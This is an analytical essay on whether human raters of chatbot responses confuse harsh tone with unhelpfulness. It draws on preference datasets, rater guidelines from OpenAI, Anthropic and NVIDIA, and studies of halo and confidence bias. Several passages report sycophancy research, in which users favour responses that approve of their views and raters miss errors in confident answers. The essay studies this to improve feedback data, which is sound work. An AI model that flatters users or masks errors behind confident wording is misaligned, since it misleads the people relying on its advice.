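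The conversations also covered only relationship problems, and people may want validation more after a quarrel than when checking a spreadsheet. The same caution applies to all three studies by Cheng and colleagues, who chose personal conflicts partly because users can't look up the answer. That makes substance hard to judge and gives approval more influence. The owner of the meal-kit business can at least check whether $7 and $6 come to more than $12. If raters can verify a criticism that easily, *a* should be larger, and the taste for approval should decide fewer ratings.

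### Most raters are in a different position from these participants

Each participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues rated a single response or chatbot, and the researchers compared the averages. Stanford University (2026) announced that users preferred the agreeable AI, but no participant chose between an agreeable response and a critical one. Separate scores and direct comparisons often give different results, so the 0.64-point advantage might not carry over to preference pairs. A rater who sees the warm approval next to the criticism might notice that only the criticism mentions the miscarriage as a reason to have waited, or might find the criticism even harsher by contrast.

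The participants were also judging advice about themselves, or advice they imagined was about them, so they resemble users who vote more than paid annotators. The participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale (2026)* were closer to the annotator's position. Across three samples, 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and another user and rated the chatbot. The ratings were meant to measure how sycophantic a chatbot seems, so they don't show whether bystanders find criticism unhelpful, but the same method could test that.

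All participants in the studies by Cheng and colleagues lived in the United States and were fluent in English. People elsewhere may differ in how directly they expect an adviser to speak.

### Experiments on tone have stopped short of harshness

Other researchers have varied a chatbot's tone without changing its verdict, as in the customer-service study *Touch Your Heart*. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) built three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot to isolate the effect of empathy. After a small pilot, the researchers doubted their assumption that users always prefer an empathetic coach.

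In the pilot, participants could see all three versions as friendly and even empathetic, and both the empathetic and standard ones were described as "like chatting with a friend". If people barely notice the difference in tone, similar ratings are weak evidence about whether tone matters. Any experiment on tone therefore needs a separate question about how warm or harsh the response seemed, to check whether participants noticed the difference. The researchers also warned that participants may have given high scores throughout to please them.

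The direct corrections that Cox, Wester and van Berkel tested were closer to harsh, but they also differed from the polite ones in content. Hosking and colleagues varied how assertive a response was, and an assertive response can be civil. None of these experiments makes the wording of a criticism harsher while keeping its content the same, and none tests rude or cold AI feedback on an essay, a piece of code or a business plan, where a blunt critic is most likely to be both unpleasant and right.

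Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Three groups would read the same criticism of the meal-kit plan, one with a friendly opening, one with no opening, and one with the opening "I can't believe you didn't add this up." Three more groups would read approving responses, in the same three tones, to a version of the plan that already charges $15. Raters would score how harsh and how useful the response seemed, then set their own price for the box. If those who read the rude criticism set the right price as often as everyone else but rated the response less useful, they would have mistaken harshness for unhelpfulness.

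## What do large preference datasets show about raters' taste in tone?

Developers and researchers have published hundreds of thousands of preference pairs, many of which happen to differ in tone. Analyses of these pairs have found no general preference for warmth. Warm or informal responses won more often in some datasets and less often in others, usually by a few percentage points. Harshness is harder to study this way because chatbots wrote most of the responses and were nearly always polite.

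### How researchers recover a taste from old labels

Preference pairs don't record why a response won, so researchers have to work out how the two responses differed and check whether that difference predicts the winner. If they pick traits in advance, such as politeness, they test only those somebody thought of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a method that finds the differences automatically.

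They first converted each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then subtracted one response's list from the other's, which should largely cancel out whatever the two responses share. With the warm and blunt criticisms of the meal-kit plan, the pricing advice would mostly disappear and "What a lovely idea" would remain.

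These 1,536 numbers have no obvious meaning, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learned to rebuild each list of differences from 32 recurring features. The network could use only about four features per pair on average, which pushes each feature towards a single recognisable difference.

To name a feature, the researchers showed a language model five pairs of responses in which the feature was strong and asked what distinguished the responses. Another model read 300 other pairs and judged which response in each better fitted the description. The researchers kept a description only if these judgments correlated with the feature's actual values.

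The last step was a regression for each feature:

log-odds that response A wins = α + β × feature + γ × difference in length

The feature's value is positive when response A has more of it and negative when response B does. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning when the responses are equally long. The researchers converted β into a change in win rate, so +10 means that responses with the feature won about ten percentage points more often than responses of the same length without it.

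The researchers first removed requests with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, so the results cover requests where taste matters most. Across the datasets, the features improved on guessing by 67% as much as a full reward model did. The figure was 93% for LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two chatbots' responses, but only 30% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early collection. The HH-RLHF features therefore leave out most of what predicts choices in that dataset.

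### Warmth won in some datasets and lost in others

Movva and colleagues studied five other datasets. PRISM has ratings from people in many countries who chatted about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. In Community Alignment, people chose among four responses that one model had written to express different values. The Reddit dataset pairs comments by human users and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, and Tulu 3 is a training mixture whose labels come mostly from an AI judge.

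These features concern warmth, empathy or their absence:

| Feature of the response | Dataset | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | Reddit | +10 | 18% |
| Generic emotional support instead of practical advice | PRISM | +7 | 11% |
| Substantial advice instead of brief, enthusiastic affirmation | HH-RLHF | +6 | 23% |
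| No pleasantries, only direct content | LMArena | +5 | 14% |
| Affirmation or good wishes | HH-RLHF | 0 | 11% |
| No expression of emotion or moral judgment | HH-RLHF | −5 | 11% |
| No "you're welcome" when the user says thanks | HH-RLHF | −5 | 4% |
| Focus on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | Community Alignment | −5 | 10% |
| Direct, task-focused answer without small talk | LMArena | −6 | 12% |
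| Impersonal advice without anecdotes | PRISM | −6 | 10% |
| Impersonal, analytical description | Community Alignment | −9 | 11% |

More than half of the Reddit features and most of the LMArena ones failed a strict significance test, so effects of a few points may be due to chance. The features' names are also unreliable. LMArena users apparently liked responses without pleasantries (+5) but disliked responses without small talk (−6), which sound the same. Movva and colleagues treat a feature's name as a starting point and advise looking at the response pairs behind it.

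The clearest pattern is that raters can prefer encouragement to practical guidance. Reddit readers and PRISM raters both favoured encouraging responses, even though these offered less that a person could act on. In the rating equation, *b* would have to be large enough to outweigh this loss of substance, unless the writer needed encouragement more than a plan, as someone who posts about a bad week at work might.

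Most annotators in Community Alignment seem to have been fairly indifferent to a focus on emotions and empathy. An average near zero could also occur if some raters loved warmth and others hated it, so that their ratings cancelled out. But the dataset has enough ratings per person to check, and its annotators differed less over this feature than over nearly any other.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured raters' preferences for named traits and found a weak preference for friendliness. Its strength score is positive when raters favour a trait and negative when they avoid it. A friendlier tone scored 0.12 in MultiPref (which includes expert and non-expert votes), 0.09 in PRISM and 0.02 in votes from a chatbot arena. Greater length scored 0.34, 0.26 and 0.16 in the same datasets. Raters also preferred politeness in MultiPref and PRISM, but showed no apparent preference for it in the arena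 votes.

### Reddit readers liked jokes, but PRISM raters liked formality

The differences between datasets are larger for informality and humour:

| Feature of the response | Dataset | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone without profanity | HH-RLHF | +14 | 11% |
| Neutral, formal tone without inflammatory or partisan language | PRISM | +9 | 10% |
| Informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 | 10% |
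| Formal, bureaucratic tone | PKU-SafeRLHF | +5 | 10% |
| Neutral, impersonal tone without first-person opinions | PRISM | +5 | 10% |
| Joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | Reddit | +3 | 11% |
| Neutral, informational tone without personal opinions | PRISM | −8 | 24% |
| Serious tone without humour | Tulu 3 | −12 | 12% |

These rows are hard to compare because the program learned separate features for each dataset, so Movva and colleagues had a language model look for the same features in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a strong advantage on LMArena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of all the features compared.

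We can't tell whether the difference comes from the raters or the requests. The same person might reward a joke in a thread about a bad haircut and punish it in an answer about abortion. The PRISM raters also disliked responses that declined to take any position on controversial topics (−14) and ones that asserted definite opinions (−8), so they seem to have wanted a balanced answer more than a cold one.

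Raters who prefer formality don't necessarily prefer harshness either, since a formal response can also be kind. If raters in PRISM and HH-RLHF wanted politeness, they might well have marked down both slang and rudeness.

### Criticism of society is different from criticism of the user

These features are closest to criticism or disagreement:

| Feature of the response | Dataset | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
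|---|---|---|---|
| Practical suggestions without ethical or systemic critique | Community Alignment | +36 | 24% |
| Optimistic framing without social critique | Community Alignment | +12 | 10% |
| No moral or political judgment | PRISM | +8 | 12% |
| Emotionally charged judgment of the user's behaviour or situation | PKU-SafeRLHF | +2 | 10% |
| Soft, euphemistic language | PKU-SafeRLHF | +2 | 22% |
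| Answer that doesn't redirect the user or challenge the premise | Reddit | +1 | 19% |
| Cautionary or corrective advice | Reddit | 0 | 11% |
| Curt, dismissive quip with no practical advice | Reddit | −3 | 10% |

Reddit readers favoured responses that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences, while Community Alignment raters disliked them. Much of the criticism in Community Alignment was aimed at society and could be irrelevant, so its raters' dislike doesn't necessarily mean they wanted flattery.

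For example, responses in the dataset that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When one user asked for help building a first website, the losing response opened with the environmental impact of web hosting. Movva and colleagues concluded that such responses probably lost because the emphasis was irrelevant. Raters who chose practical suggestions over systemic critique may also have found the critique irrelevant.

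The Reddit results are more relevant to harshness because people wrote the comments, and people are rude more often than chatbots are. Like paid annotators, the readers who upvote are mostly bystanders. They were indifferent to corrective advice, and the curt, dismissive quips lost only three points. Terse replies without elaboration also lost three points, so readers may have penalized the quips mostly for lacking detail. However, both effects are small enough to be chance, and a quip without advice can't show how readers treat a rude comment that is right.

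### People preferred less human-like wording

*HumT DumT* found, across more than 400,000 examples, that preferred responses were less warm and less human-like. It measured how human-like a response was by comparing how probable GPT-2, an early language model, rated the text after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it rated the same text after "It said". "Hello!" scores high because people say it, while a block of computer code scores low. Warmth was measured in a similar way, by comparing speakers such as a friend or mentor with a stranger or dictator.

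Preferred responses scored lower for human-like tone in all five preference datasets, including PRISM, HH-RLHF and Reddit. They also scored lower for social closeness. The gap in human-like tone was largest in PRISM, where preferred responses scored about 4% lower. Preferred greetings scored 3% higher for human-like tone, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The result seems to contradict the taste for encouragement and informality that Movva and colleagues found among Reddit readers. This may be partly because the measure used only the first 300 characters of a response, where pleasantries such as "I'd be happy to help" tend to appear. Responses with low human-like scores also tended to be longer, and raters often favour longer responses. Movva and colleagues controlled for length, but the comparison of human-like scores did not. One of the five datasets, UltraFeedback,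 contains ratings by an AI instead of people.

*Feedback Forensics* found that PRISM raters favoured a friendlier tone, but in *HumT DumT* the responses they preferred scored lower for warmth. The two measures of warmth can differ because a response can be courteous and attentive without sounding like a friend.

A user study tested the preference more directly. The researchers retrained one of Meta's Llama 3 models on 500 pairs of responses in which the winner was less human-like. They then picked 500 requests to which the retrained model responded in a clearly less human-like way than the original. They asked 492 people in the United States, across a pilot and the full study, which response they preferred, and decided each comparison by a majority of three votes. The retrained model won 40% of comparisons and the original won 36%, a difference that could easily be chance. On requests from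 PRISM, the retrained model won 44% and the original won 35%.

Participants who chose the original model called it friendly, personable and engaging, and one said it felt "less robotic". Those who chose the retrained model often said it was less wordy, more to the point or more informative, which are reasons to find a response useful. Others disliked warmth that seemed fake. When asked how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family, the original model began by saying it was sorry. "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry," a participant wrote. Another complained of "bestie vibes" in an answer about why the sky is blue.

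The retrained model's advice about the bereaved child still recommended sensitivity and honesty, so the comparison was between a warm response and a neutral one. The results therefore don't show that people want a harsh chatbot. The researchers had also tried simply instructing a model to sound less human, but people disliked those responses because they seemed mechanical and awkward. Removing pleasantries may help up to a point, after which the response puts people off.

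### Early chatbot users rewarded support for their views

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) looked at a response's verdict as well as its tone, using votes from Chatbot Arena, now LMArena. Like a 2023 regression on sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues, it started from a fixed list of properties. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo scored each response on properties such as friendliness, politeness and support for the user's views, and counted its errors. A single regression on 29 properties then estimated, for each one, how often a response would win if it were better in that respect and equal in all others. An estimate of 50% means that the property makes no difference.

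Users voted for responses with fewer severe errors, but less consistently than GPT-4-Turbo did when it judged the same pairs:

| Response has fewer errors of this kind | Users | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% |

This supports the idea that *a*, the weight on substance, can be small when mistakes are hard to see. The comparison is biased in GPT-4-Turbo's favor, though, because the same model decided what counted as an error. Human checkers agreed with about 85% of the errors it marked. The chatbots were also much weaker than today's, averaging 0.59 severe errors per response.

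Among 388 requests that expressed a personal opinion, users favoured support for that opinion more than any other property of a response. They paid little attention to whether a response corrected mistakes or biases in what they had written. These users were voting on their own conversations, so the result fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people rated approval of their own conduct above criticism of it.

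Users' reactions to tone depended on the request. When someone had expressed feelings, empathy was the most favoured property, although there were only 121 such requests. Friendliness was among the three most favoured properties in small talk and discussions of values. Politeness was among the three least favoured there and in several other kinds of request, including unsafe ones and exam questions.

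This result is odd because the instructions to GPT-4-Turbo defined a polite response as one that was respectful and avoided any abruptness. If users really disliked politeness, they would prefer a somewhat abrupt chatbot. But there are two less interesting explanations, and both apply to the other datasets too.

### A regression can credit the wrong feature

Polite language often comes with a refusal, as in "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request," which doesn't help the person who asked. Refusing had the largest negative effect on LMArena, at −31 points, and cautious, noncommittal wording had an effect of −21. If the regression doesn't capture refusals perfectly, it may attribute some of their negative effect to politeness.

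Friendly responses can also have worse content. *HumT DumT* prints one pair in which a user asks a chatbot how old it is. The rejected response claims to be 30 years old, and the preferred one explains that it is an AI without a physical form. The preferred response is less human-like, but it is also true. In another pair, a user asks how to make some code run asynchronously. The rejected response opens with a cheerful offer to help, while the preferred one starts listing ways to do it.

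The verdict creates a similar problem. The rating equation can be adapted to preference pairs by replacing each quantity with the difference between the two responses:

log-odds that A wins = *a* × difference in substance + *b* × difference in tone + *c* × difference in verdict

Suppose raters don't care about tone, so *b* is 0, but they like approval, so *c* is 1. Suppose also that responses are equal in substance and that warm ones are, on average, half a unit more approving than blunt ones. A regression that includes only tone will then estimate *b* at roughly 0.5, wrongly suggesting that raters prefer warmth. If warm responses tend to have worse substance, the regression can instead underestimate a real taste for warmth or fail to detect it.

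Movva and colleagues tested each feature separately and controlled only for length. Even that control was incomplete, because long explanations or anecdotes still had a 29-point advantage on Reddit. They note that their features predict choices but may not cause them. Li and colleagues included many properties in one regression, which helps, but it can't reliably separate the effects of properties that nearly always occur together.

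Researchers can sometimes check for a specific confounder. On LMArena, responses that avoided sexual content lost 14 points. To test whether refusals explained this, Movva and colleagues removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal, 8.8% of the dataset, and the effect did not change. A similar check for harshness would keep only pairs in which both responses reach the same verdict and give the same reasons, which would leave few pairs in most datasets.

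### Few pairs contain a harsh response

A dataset can show raters' taste in tone only if the responses they compare differ in tone. Movva and colleagues call the differences within pairs "measurable preferences" and the differences that predict raters' choices "expressed preferences". PRISM used 21 models, and its pairs vary in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment used one model and asked it to vary the values it expressed, so the style stayed fairly consistent. Its raters therefore had less opportunity to show a taste in tone.

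Harsh responses are rare, even where tone varies. In Li and colleagues' study, responses averaged 2.78 out of 3 for politeness and 2.90 for harmlessness, which included not being insulting. *HumT DumT* notes that chatbots seldom produce cold language because developers design them to seem friendly. Most contrasts in tone are between a friendly and a neutral response, or between two polite responses that differ slightly.

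Even a large dataset may contain too few useful comparisons to measure how much raters penalize harshness. Suppose one pair in a thousand sets a harsh response against a civil one with the same content. A collection of 100,000 pairs would then contain 100 such comparisons. If the harsh response won 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate would run from about 30% to 50%, so the penalty could be severe or almost zero. The automatic method might not even give harshness its own feature, since it learned only 32 features per dataset. The comparison across datasets also left out any feature present in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs.

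We also can't estimate the penalty for harshness by extending the trend from friendly to neutral responses. Ratings could stay flat over the range of tones that chatbots normally use and then drop sharply when the tone turns harsh. For example, a rater may not care whether a review of a meal-kit plan opens with "What a lovely idea" but still object to "I can't believe you didn't add this up."

Developers can check a dataset for this gap before they pay for labels, because identifying and naming the features requires only the responses. If no feature separates harsh wording from civil wording, they could write some harsh responses with sound content for raters to compare.

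## Can instructions and separate scores keep tone out of helpfulness ratings?

Instructions and separate scores probably help, but they don't reliably keep tone out of ratings. When Hosking and colleagues asked raters to judge factual accuracy separately from other qualities, the raters still marked fewer errors in responses that sounded confident. Some developers have also told raters to mark down rude or judgemental responses, so a rater who gives a harsh response a low score may be following instructions.

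### Early instructions left room for tone

OpenAI's instructions to raters for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, separated helpfulness from kindness. An excerpt in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) defines "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless". A helpful response followed the user's intention and helped with the task, for example by writing clearly and not rambling. Kindness and respect came under "harmless". A rude but useful review of the meal-kit plan would therefore be helpful but not entirely harmless.

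Raters then had to combine these qualities into a single ranking, so tone could affect the result again. While collecting training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. The rude review could win under the first rule and lose under the second, even if every rater's opinion of it stayed the same. In borderline evaluations, raters had to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. Most people expect customer assistants to be polite, so raters could legitimately consider tone when answering that question.

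Raters also marked on the form whether each response expressed moral judgment, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. OpenAI chose raters partly for their ability to spot sensitive text, which included anything "judgemental" enough to provoke strong negative feelings. These raters may notice harshness more than the average user does.

In one evaluation, OpenAI told raters to penalise rudeness. The models had to continue a sentence respectfully, even if the sentence itself was offensive. Raters scored each continuation for toxicity, which included rudeness and disrespect, and separately for plausibility. They then ranked the continuations. If all of them were plausible, raters had to rank a slightly ruder one below a slightly less plausible one, so a rater who did this was not making a mistake.

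Anthropic gave its raters more freedom when it collected HH-RLHF, largely letting them decide what "helpful" meant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Raters chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect much fact-checking, and raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Raters and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, when guessing would produce about 50%.

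Instructions this loose let raters count kindness as part of good help, so the labels can't show whether raters mistook harshness for unhelpfulness or had a broad idea of help. Anthropic also collected judgments of harmful responses, including toxic ones, but in a separate set of conversations.

Raters may also lack the time to judge substance. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes a 2023 Bloomberg investigation into contractors who reviewed responses from Bard, then Google's chatbot. Google's guidelines didn't require "a rigorous fact check", and contractors sometimes had as little as three minutes. In one training example, they had to assess Bard's dosage advice for a blood-pressure drug. A rater who can't check the dose can still tell whether the response is friendly, so rushed checking lowers *a*, the weight on substance.

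### A rule against preachiness can punish correct disagreement

Some later instructions dealt with tone more directly. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on project documents in which contractors gave the lowest scores to "very preachy, judgemental" responses. "Preachy" included nudging users to change their view.

A rater who follows such a rule is carrying out the developer's decision to penalise a certain manner, not confusing harshness with unhelpfulness. But someone who later studies the ratings without seeing the instructions could easily mistake the developer's policy for the raters' own taste, because one sentence in a guideline could produce the same pattern in the data as thousands of raters who dislike being lectured.

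A rule like this is reasonable because irrelevant lectures are a problem of content as well as tone. Someone who asks for a steak recipe usually doesn't want a paragraph about the ethics of eating meat, and that paragraph takes up space that could have gone to the recipe.

But good criticism also nudges people to change their view. "Each box costs $13 and sells for $12" should make the meal-kit owner think less of the plan. Warm wording doesn't solve the problem, because even the kindest criticism is meant to change the owner's mind. Only the two approving responses clearly comply with the rule, and both are wrong. A rule meant to discourage a bad manner can therefore end up penalizing disagreement.

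How often this happens depends on how raters interpret the rule. One rater might exempt factual corrections, while another might count any unrequested disagreement as preachy. A narrower rule could penalise moral advice unrelated to the request but not relevant corrections. Raters would still find that distinction hard to apply to personal conflicts. A user who asks for help writing an angry message to a sister-in-law might need to hear that they are partly to blame, but whether that is a correction or a sermon depends on who was right.

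### NVIDIA told raters to reward corrections

The chipmaker NVIDIA took a different approach in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for training reward models. Under the published guidelines, raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on the same five scales as in HelpSteer, including helpfulness and correctness, and also marked it as safe or unsafe. Bullying, harassment and swearing made a response unsafe, but there was no score for ordinary bluntness.

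The correctness score came with a checkbox for responses that failed to address a false premise or mistake in the prompt. If the meal-kit owner asked how to spend the profits, a cheerful list of investments should lose points for not mentioning that the business has no profits. But a later page of the guidelines describes the same box as "Instruction is based on a false premise". A rater who read only that version might tick the box even if the response had corrected the mistake.

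One of the worked examples suggests that a curt response can be perfectly helpful. In it, a user asks for a "Yes or No" answer on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same answer gets 3, presumably because the user asked for one word.

In another example, which is closer to harshness, someone asks how to prevent and treat eczema. The response suggests that their body and soul may be tainted and recommends better hygiene and spiritual guidance. It gets 1 for helpfulness, 0 for correctness and 3 for coherence, and it fails the safety check. Raters can learn from the coherence score that an insulting response can still be clear. But because the response is also false, the example doesn't show them how to score one that is insulting but correct.

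NVIDIA also had raters compare the responses. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, they had to consider, in order, whether a response followed instructions, whether it was correct, how well it was formatted and how clear it was. They had to prefer a response that pushed back on a false premise. Tone was not on the list, but raters judging clarity had to favour responses that were "generally better written", which could include tone. If two responses tied on everything else, raters had to choose the shorter one. The blunt criticism of the meal-kit plan gives the same advice as the warm one in fewer words, so raters should prefer it.

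We don't know how closely the raters followed these rules, but their agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after NVIDIA improved the process, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. NVIDIA gave clearer guidance on difficult cases, but it also removed unreliable raters, kept only the three most similar sets of scores for each response and had people review every annotation at least twice.

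Raters may agree because they share a dislike of bluntness, and filtering out scores that differ can strengthen the effect of that bias. Suppose four raters give a blunt criticism 2 for helpfulness and a fifth, who doesn't mind the tone, gives it 4. Keeping the three most similar scores would discard the only unbiased rating. NVIDIA's quality checks and filters excluded about half of all annotations, and those procedures would not distinguish a careless outlier from an unusually fair-minded one.

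### Raters marked fewer errors in confident responses

Hosking and colleagues tested whether the style of a response affects scores that should not depend on style. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and used hidden instructions to vary the style. For a hesitant style, they told the models to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if they didn't know the topic. For a confident style, they asked for authoritative, assertive and persuasive responses. Two other instructions made the language simpler or more complex.

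One group of raters gave each response an overall score, and a second group looked for seven kinds of error. A third group rated how assertive and complex the responses were, which confirmed that the hidden instructions had worked.

The group looking for errors had fairly good instructions. The researchers asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and to judge each kind of error separately where possible. For example, information that is correct but irrelevant should pass on factual accuracy and fail on relevance. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 responses themselves, about 60 in each style.

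This is how often each group found factual errors, leaving out responses that refused the request:

| Style of the response | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in confident responses as in hesitant ones, but raters marked errors less than a third as often in the confident ones. The raters' error rate was over half the researchers' rate for hesitant responses and about a tenth of it for confident ones. The pattern was the same for misrepresenting information in the request, which raters marked in 8.5% of hesitant responses and 2.6% of confident ones, while the researchers found it in 14.6% and 19.3%.

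The researchers' own percentages are rough because they come from only about 60 responses per style. The researchers also knew what the study was about and didn't claim to be unbiased. But these problems probably don't explain the whole gap between raters and researchers on confident responses.

Raters may have been too rushed to separate accuracy from confidence. They earned 60p for each pair of responses they checked for errors, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. At that rate, they would have spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. Raters with so little time might look up only the claims that sound doubtful, and in a hesitant response all the claims sound doubtful. More time might therefore reduce the bias even with the same instructions.

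Harshness and confidence are different, but they often occur together. "This plan loses money" is blunt and confident, while "It might be worth another look at the price" is gentle and hesitant. If raters mark fewer errors in confident text, a blunt criticism could gain points for correctness while losing points for unkindness. The competence effect in Amabile's research on book reviewers also suggests that harsh criticism could score higher for correctness.

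More assertive responses also got higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, and hesitant responses got the lowest. Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether sounding assertive made a response seem better or whether good responses came across as more assertive. The assertiveness question also covered how persuasive a response was, and people are likely to find good responses persuasive.

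In an earlier stage of the study, the researchers asked raters whether a response was harmful or likely to cause offence, but dropped the question because raters said yes for fewer than 1% of responses. We can't tell from the experiment whether raters would find imaginary errors in a rude response or miss real ones.

### Looking for errors may change the overall score

The raters who checked for errors also gave each response an overall score. Hosking and colleagues compared these scores with those from raters who had never seen the list of errors. Nearly every kind of error correlated more strongly with the first group's scores. The researchers concluded that looking for particular errors had primed people to give those errors more weight.

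That is plausible, but the comparison is flawed. In the checklist group, the same person marked the errors and gave the overall score, while the other group's scores came from people who may not have noticed the same errors. The correlation between errors and scores would therefore be higher in the checklist group even if the checklist influenced no one. A halo effect would raise it too. A better test would compare both groups' overall scores with the errors the researchers found.

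The average scores suggest that any effect was small. In the first experiment, the model Falcon averaged 3.79 from raters without the checklist and 3.66 from raters with it. Raters had marked the fewest errors of most kinds in texts by the model MPT, which went from 3.76 to 3.77 and overtook Falcon. Texts from the original datasets, included for comparison, fell from third place out of five to last. The changes are in the direction expected if the checklist made raters care more about errors, but differences of a tenth of a point could easily be chance.

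If checklists do prime raters, a list of factual and logical errors might draw their attention away from tone. OpenAI's form for InstructGPT could have had the opposite effect, since raters had to say whether each response expressed moral judgment before ranking the responses. A developer who adds a separate rudeness score to keep rudeness out of the helpfulness score might instead make raters more annoyed by rude responses.

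In a later article, *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, Hosking (2024) recommends fair pay, precise definitions, careful training and a diverse group of raters. He doesn't expect these measures to solve the problem, because there are probably other biases like the one for assertiveness, and finding them all seems impossible. He would rather have developers measure directly whether responses are useful.

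### A high correlation can hide a penalty for tone

The HelpSteer datasets show how closely separate scores can follow one another. HelpSteer2 used newer models and more raters than *HelpSteer* (2023) did. These are the correlations with helpfulness that Wang and colleagues report:

| Score | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
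| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Raters seem to have based helpfulness almost entirely on whether a response was correct, and hardly at all on its length. A correlation of 0.94 means that correctness can account for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness scores (0.94 squared), which would appear to leave little for tone to explain.

Wang and colleagues think correctness became more important because the newer models nearly always wrote coherently, so responses differed mainly in accuracy. Part of the increase may instead come from averaging. HelpSteer had one rater per response, while HelpSteer2 averaged the scores of several raters who broadly agreed. Averaging reduces random error, which makes any real correlation look stronger.

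We would also expect a strong link between correctness and helpfulness, because wrong advice is rarely helpful and NVIDIA defined the two scores in similar terms. To get full marks for correctness, a response had to include every necessary detail and complete the task, which is most of what people mean by helpful.

A halo effect would produce the same high correlation. Suppose a rater gives the warm criticism of the meal-kit plan 4 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness, then finds the blunt one rude and gives it 3 for both. Helpfulness and correctness match for each response, but tone has lowered both of the blunt one's scores. A researcher who compared responses with equal correctness scores to isolate the effect of tone would find no penalty for bluntness, because the correctness scores would already include the penalty.

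The numbers contain a hint that individual raters' impressions did affect both scores. After NVIDIA's filtering, agreement between raters was about 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness. A standard formula estimates how reliable the average of three such raters is:

reliability = (3 × 0.79) / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92

If raters' mistakes on helpfulness were unrelated to their mistakes on correctness, the correlation between the two average scores could not be much higher than 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The actual correlation was 0.94, so raters who overrated a response's helpfulness probably tended to overrate its correctness too.

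The difference is small, and the calculation is approximate because NVIDIA removed outlying scores. The difference also doesn't prove a halo effect, since a rater who mistakes a true claim for a false one will reasonably lower both scores, whatever the response's tone.

*HelpSteer* also reports a regression that predicted helpfulness from the other four scores, all of which were statistically significant predictors. None of them measured tone, so the regression can't show how much tone would have added to the prediction. Having the same rater score tone as well might not reveal its effect either, because a halo effect could distort that score too. It is safer to have different people judge accuracy, as Hosking and colleagues did.

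### Comparisons give tone a chance to break ties

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparing two responses produces better data than scoring them separately, though developers often assume it does. Their 33 annotators did both. Agreement between annotators was 0.48 for separate scores and 0.43 for comparisons, on the same kind of scale that NVIDIA used. But the two formats produced disagreement about different responses, as how far two people disagreed in one format correlated only weakly (0.2) with how far they disagreed in the other.

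The same annotator's choices often differed between formats, but the scores favoured one response and the comparison favoured the other in only 12% of cases. In most mismatches, the annotator expressed no preference in one format and made a definite choice in the other.

Helpfulness scores and preferences matched far better in NVIDIA's data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two responses' helpfulness scores and raters' preference between them, compared with 0.55 for Dsouza and Kovatchev. NVIDIA's detailed guidelines may have helped, since Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately kept their instructions general. But NVIDIA's raters also compared the two responses right after scoring them, which made it easy to be consistent, while Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators did the two tasks at different times. NVIDIA's researchers also averaged several people's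 answers.

Tone is most likely to matter when a rater thinks two responses are about equally useful. Someone who scores them separately can give both the warm and the blunt criticism 4 out of 4. In a forced comparison, they have to find a reason to prefer one. NVIDIA's form had no option for equally good responses, and raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. NVIDIA saw this as evidence that comparisons pick up finer differences in quality, but some of those differences could be in tone.

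Developers can limit tone's influence on training data by discarding weak preferences. For InstructGPT, OpenAI encouraged raters to record ties, then left them out of the reward model's training data. Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the rater had expressed more than the weakest preference. NVIDIA left out the 22% of comparisons in which raters' average preference rounded to zero. These filters should remove many pairs that differ only in warmth, if raters care only a little about warmth. They wouldn't remove a pair in which raters strongly disliked one response for being rude.

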